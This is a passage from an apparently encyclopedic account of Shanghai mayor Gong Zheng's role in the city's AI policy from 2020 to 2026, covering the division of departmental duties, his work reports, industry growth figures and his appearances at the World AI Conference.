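Zhu, who was 54, had spent much of his career in public finance, including a period as a deputy finance minister. Caixin's *人事观察｜仕途深耕浙江辗转湖南、财政部 54岁朱忠明当选上海市长* (2026) reports that the full congress elected him mayor on 30 September. Lianhe Zaobao was therefore correct to call him mayor on 27 October. The city website's profile of him as acting mayor describes his position before the vote.

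Gong joined the national legislature's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee on 6 November, alongside Mao Weiming, a former governor of Hunan, who was given the same rank. Gong was one of twelve officials on Caixin's list, all of whom had stepped down as provincial leaders in the previous two months or so. Seven, including Gong, had led governments, and five had been party secretaries. Nothing in the announcement distinguishes Gong from the other eleven as either disgraced or marked for promotion.

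## How AI entered the mayor's work

Shanghai had an AI policy more than two years before Gong arrived. In November 2017, when he was Governor of Shandong, Shanghai published a plan for an AI industry worth more than 100 billion yuan by 2020, China Daily reported. The first World AI Conference (WAIC) followed in 2018. Li Qiang recalled in a later speech that Xi Jinping had sent the conference a letter of congratulation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI Conference* (2024).

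At that first conference, vice-mayor Zhou Bo promised action plans and wider use of AI in manufacturing, finance and pharmaceuticals, according to Shine's *Shanghai to develop AI technologies and applications as a "strategic choice"* (2018). When Gong became acting mayor in March 2020, he took over a policy that already had a target, a set of favoured industries and a yearly showcase. He had led a provincial government with its own AI guideline, but any new mayor of Shanghai would have inherited the same programme.

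### Who was responsible for AI

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), a local law, is the clearest statement of who did what. The congress's standing committee adopted it in September 2022. Article 5 requires the city government to lead the industry's development, draw up plans for it and help solve its major problems. As head of that government, Gong had overall responsibility for AI, as he did for other city services such as schools and drainage.

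Article 6 divides the work among departments. The table matches four of these departments with the officials named in three undated Shanghai Municipal Government lists of duties: *Vice Mayor: Chen Jie*, *Vice Mayor: Liu Duo* and *Executive Vice Mayor*.

| Department | Main AI task under Article 6 | Supervising official |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of Economy and Informatization | Planning and promoting the industry | Chen Jie |
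| Administration for Market Regulation | Standards, testing and product quality | Chen Jie |
| Commission of Science and Technology | Research and the governance of AI technology | Liu Duo |
| Development and Reform Commission | Major projects and infrastructure | Wu Wei |

Liu also supervised the Data Bureau and the city's digital transformation. A separate cybersecurity department handled network security and online content.

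Gong's list of duties from November 2023, on the Shanghai Municipal Government's page *Mayor of Shanghai*, includes development and reform but not AI. Development and reform gave him one direct link to AI, because the Development and Reform Commission coordinates large AI projects. Under Article 13, it also shares the planning of computing infrastructure with the Commission of Economy and Informatization.

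That link may have been temporary. All nine areas on Gong's list also appear in some form on the list for Wu Wei, who was executive vice-mayor in 2024. Wu supervises the Development and Reform Commission but only "assists" with the finance and audit bureaus, which suggests that the mayor usually handled finance and audit and the executive vice-mayor handled the rest. Gong's list may have been longer than usual in late 2023 because he was covering a vacancy, in which case he would have passed development and reform to Wu. But a mayor and his senior deputy can also share fields, and the two lists alone don't show which explanation is right.

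Preparations for WAIC followed the formal division of responsibilities fairly closely. Vice-Mayor Zhang Wei attended the February 2022 meeting that began work on that year's conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022). The commission's director, Wu Jincheng, presented the 2023 plans to the press (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2023). Chen Jie did so the following year, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024). The vice-mayors and the commission handled the routine work of AI policy under Gong.

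### AI in the work reports

In his January 2021 work report, published by the Shanghai Municipal People's Government, Gong named AI, integrated circuits and biomedicine as three "leading industries" that the city aimed to double in size under its plan for 2021 to 2025. He also promised faster work on an AI district at Maqiao, which he listed with business parks and redevelopment areas. At this stage, the reports described AI mainly as a sector the city wanted to enlarge.

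By his 2024 report, ChatGPT had set off a worldwide race to build large AI models, and the programme had become more specific. Gong reported new policies to support large models and intelligent robots, a new institute for AI in science, and the launch of public AI computing platforms. He promised clusters of computing centres and an "Intelligent Robot+" initiative for the year ahead. He put the output of the three leading industries at 1.6 trillion yuan in 2023 but gave no separate figure for AI, so AI's contribution to the growth cannot be worked out from the total.

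Later in 2024 the city issued a plan to apply large models across its economy and public services. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted 60 models officially registered by then.

By Gong's last work report, delivered on 3 February 2026, the emphasis had moved from building an AI industry to using AI in other industries. China Daily's *Shanghai accelerates 'AI+' integration, innovation in key industries in 2026* (2026) reports that he promised more computing power, more data and specialised AI models for particular industries, wider use of intelligent devices, and at least 50 advanced smart factories within the year.

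The factory target is hard to interpret, although the number of factories is easy to check. In 2023 the city had established three "national benchmark" smart factories and 19 "demonstration" ones, and "advanced" may not mean the same as either label. A count of factories also doesn't measure whether AI made any of them more productive.

"AI+" was not a new phrase for Gong, since Shandong had used it for its guideline in 2019. But by 2026 the central government was using the same slogan for its own policy, which is a much simpler explanation for its appearance in a Shanghai report than Gong bringing it from Shandong.

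#### How much the industry grew

At WAIC in September 2022, Gong said that the city's larger AI companies, those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, had a combined output of more than 300 billion yuan in 2021 (Wang, 2022, *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai*). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 637 billion yuan for 394 companies above the same threshold, up 39.5 per cent in a year.

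By those figures, the industry roughly doubled in four years. They also imply a 2024 total of about 457 billion yuan, so more than half of the increase since 2021 came in 2025. Shanghai had been promoting AI since 2017, so such a late jump was probably due more to worldwide demand than to anything new in the mayor's programme. Some of it may also come from small companies crossing the revenue threshold, which adds them to the total.

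AI was still smaller than the city's biggest industries. In the February 2026 report, Gong named electronics, life and health, cars and high-end equipment among the sectors that had formed clusters worth a trillion yuan, according to the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

#### The article and the briefing of 2026

In March 2026 Gong published a signed article in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a national newspaper. On AI, it repeats the work report almost item by item. *Shanghai mayor outlines 2026 priorities* (2026), the Shanghai Municipal Government's summary of the article, again lists AI as one of three leading industries, followed by "AI+", computing power, industry data and specialised models. The summary's passage on public safety covers construction, fire protection and policing but does not mention risks from AI.

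Two months later, on 18 May, Gong presented the city's new five-year plan to Chinese and foreign reporters. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's English summary, *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2026), includes his answers on basic research, opening the economy, and the ageing population, but does not mention AI.

With Gong in attendance that day, Tang Wenkan, the director of the Commission of Economy and Informatization, announced another 1 billion yuan a year for five years to help AI companies grow. According to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026), the policy would let companies develop first and pay for resources such as computing later. The yearly sum is less than 0.2 per cent of the industry's reported size in 2025. Gong's own role was to present the general plan, and he left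 the AI money to the department in charge of it.

### Gong at the World AI Conference

WAIC was the occasion on which Gong dealt with AI most publicly. What he did there varied from year to year.

| Year | Gong's part | Other officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Presided at the opening as acting mayor | Li Qiang, then party secretary, spoke |
| 2021 | Presided at the opening | Li Qiang spoke |
| 2022 | Spoke at the opening | Vice-Mayor Zhang Wei joined the early preparations |
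| 2023 | Attended the opening and toured the exhibition | Chen Jining, party secretary, spoke |
| 2024 | Unclear | Li Qiang, now premier, spoke |
| 2025 | Unclear | Li Qiang gave a keynote speech |
| 2026 | Chaired a meeting on preparations; met foreign guests | Chen Jining met the computer scientist Richard Sutton |

Gong presided at ceremonies of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020 and 2021. Presiding at a Chinese official ceremony mostly means opening the proceedings and introducing the speakers. The job often goes to the second-ranking official when the first-ranking one gives the speech, so Gong's role reflected his rank. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020) describes the 2020 ceremony, held twelve days before his election as mayor. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's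 *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) and Xinmin Evening News (2021) both record him as presiding in 2021.

The exception is 2022, when Gong gave a speech, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022). A year later Chen Jining spoke instead. Gong was in the audience, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). Before the ceremony, he and Chen looked at chips, large models and humanoid robots, and visited the stands of companies including Tencent and Ant Group, Wen Hui Bao (2023) reported.

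In 2024 the conference took on a larger diplomatic role. Its organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name, China Daily reported, and the opening ceremony produced a Shanghai Declaration on the subject. The city co-hosted the event with the foreign ministry and several other national bodies, according to UNIDO (2024), the United Nations agency for industrial development. Li Qiang, who had spoken in 2020 and 2021 as Gong's superior in Shanghai, returned in 2024 as premier. He gave the keynote speech again in 2025, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). A mayor speaking alongside the premier would have been a minor figure.

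#### The conference of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, three days before the last World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) of his term, Gong chaired an executive meeting of the city government on preparations for the event. According to the fullest account, a machine-translated news item on the trading site Webull, he asked officials to put all their efforts into the final stage, "under the strong leadership of the municipal party committee". The meeting also discussed low-carbon farming.

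The rest of the account attributes its points to the meeting, as Chinese official news often does, so readers cannot separate Gong's views from the agreed text. The meeting described AI as moving from an "auxiliary tool" to an "intelligent partner". It called for AI systems to help run the conference, for more support with capital and talent, and for companies to turn laboratory results into products quickly. These instructions concern organisation and industry, not AI safety. They show Gong using his general authority over the city government to direct AI-related work.

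The conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Its main diplomatic result was an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), although about 80 countries and international organisations had sent representatives to the governance meeting. The agreement is between states, so it belongs to China's foreign policy. There is no evidence that Gong negotiated it, and his government contributed by hosting the conference.

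The commercial results were closer to a mayor's usual business. Investors signed 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) also reports more than 400,000 visitors and a record 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases, up 25 per cent on the year before. As with the projects at Lin-gang, these figures are for signed deals and planned purchases, not actual spending.

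### What Gong said about safety and governance

Most of Gong's recorded remarks on AI are promotional. In Shanghai Daily's *The growing influence of AI stressed at WAIC opening* (2021), he says that Shanghai "will always stand in the forefront of pursuing AI development". The quoted parts of his 2022 conference speech concern the growth of the industry and its supply chain. The speech may also have covered safety, since a newspaper reporting on business would naturally quote the output figures.

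The party secretaries he served under spoke more directly about risk. At the opening in 2021, Li Qiang called for a rational response to AI's risks and a better balance between development and security, and he wanted Shanghai to produce its own model of laws, standards and supervision. In 2023, Chen Jining called for safety guidelines and ethical norms. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen spoke in 2025 of building a robust governance framework when he met experts including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI.

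Li and Chen gave the main speeches at WAIC, which were expected to include a passage on governance, while Gong presided and had little occasion to discuss it. The contrast therefore doesn't show that they worried about AI and he did not, but it does mean that statements about safety from "Shanghai's leaders" in these years were not necessarily the mayor's.

The safety provisions in Shanghai's AI law should not be credited to Gong personally, since the city's legislature adopted the law. Article 16 encourages developers of algorithms that affect the public interest to send evaluation reports to the Commission of Economy and Informatization and to explain in plain terms how the algorithms work. This is one of the more concrete safeguards in the law, though developers can decline.

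Gong came closest to making a statement on AI governance on 16 July 2026, seven weeks before he resigned, when he met Alexander De Croo, the head of the United Nations Development Programme. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026) reports that he hoped the programme would help "refine global AI governance" and make Shanghai a "resilient and safe city". This wording is from the city's English summary, which does not specify any rule he favoured or any danger he had in mind. "Safe city" most likely refers to ordinary urban safety. The next day, when he met the Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, he raised AI only as a field for scientific cooperation, alongside tourism.

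Even the remark to De Croo followed national policy. During a visit in April 2025, Xi had urged Shanghai to lead in both developing and governing AI, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the national planning agency, presented the coming conference as a way to strengthen international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). A mayor receiving a senior United Nations official that week would have been expected to mention AI governance whatever he thought of it.
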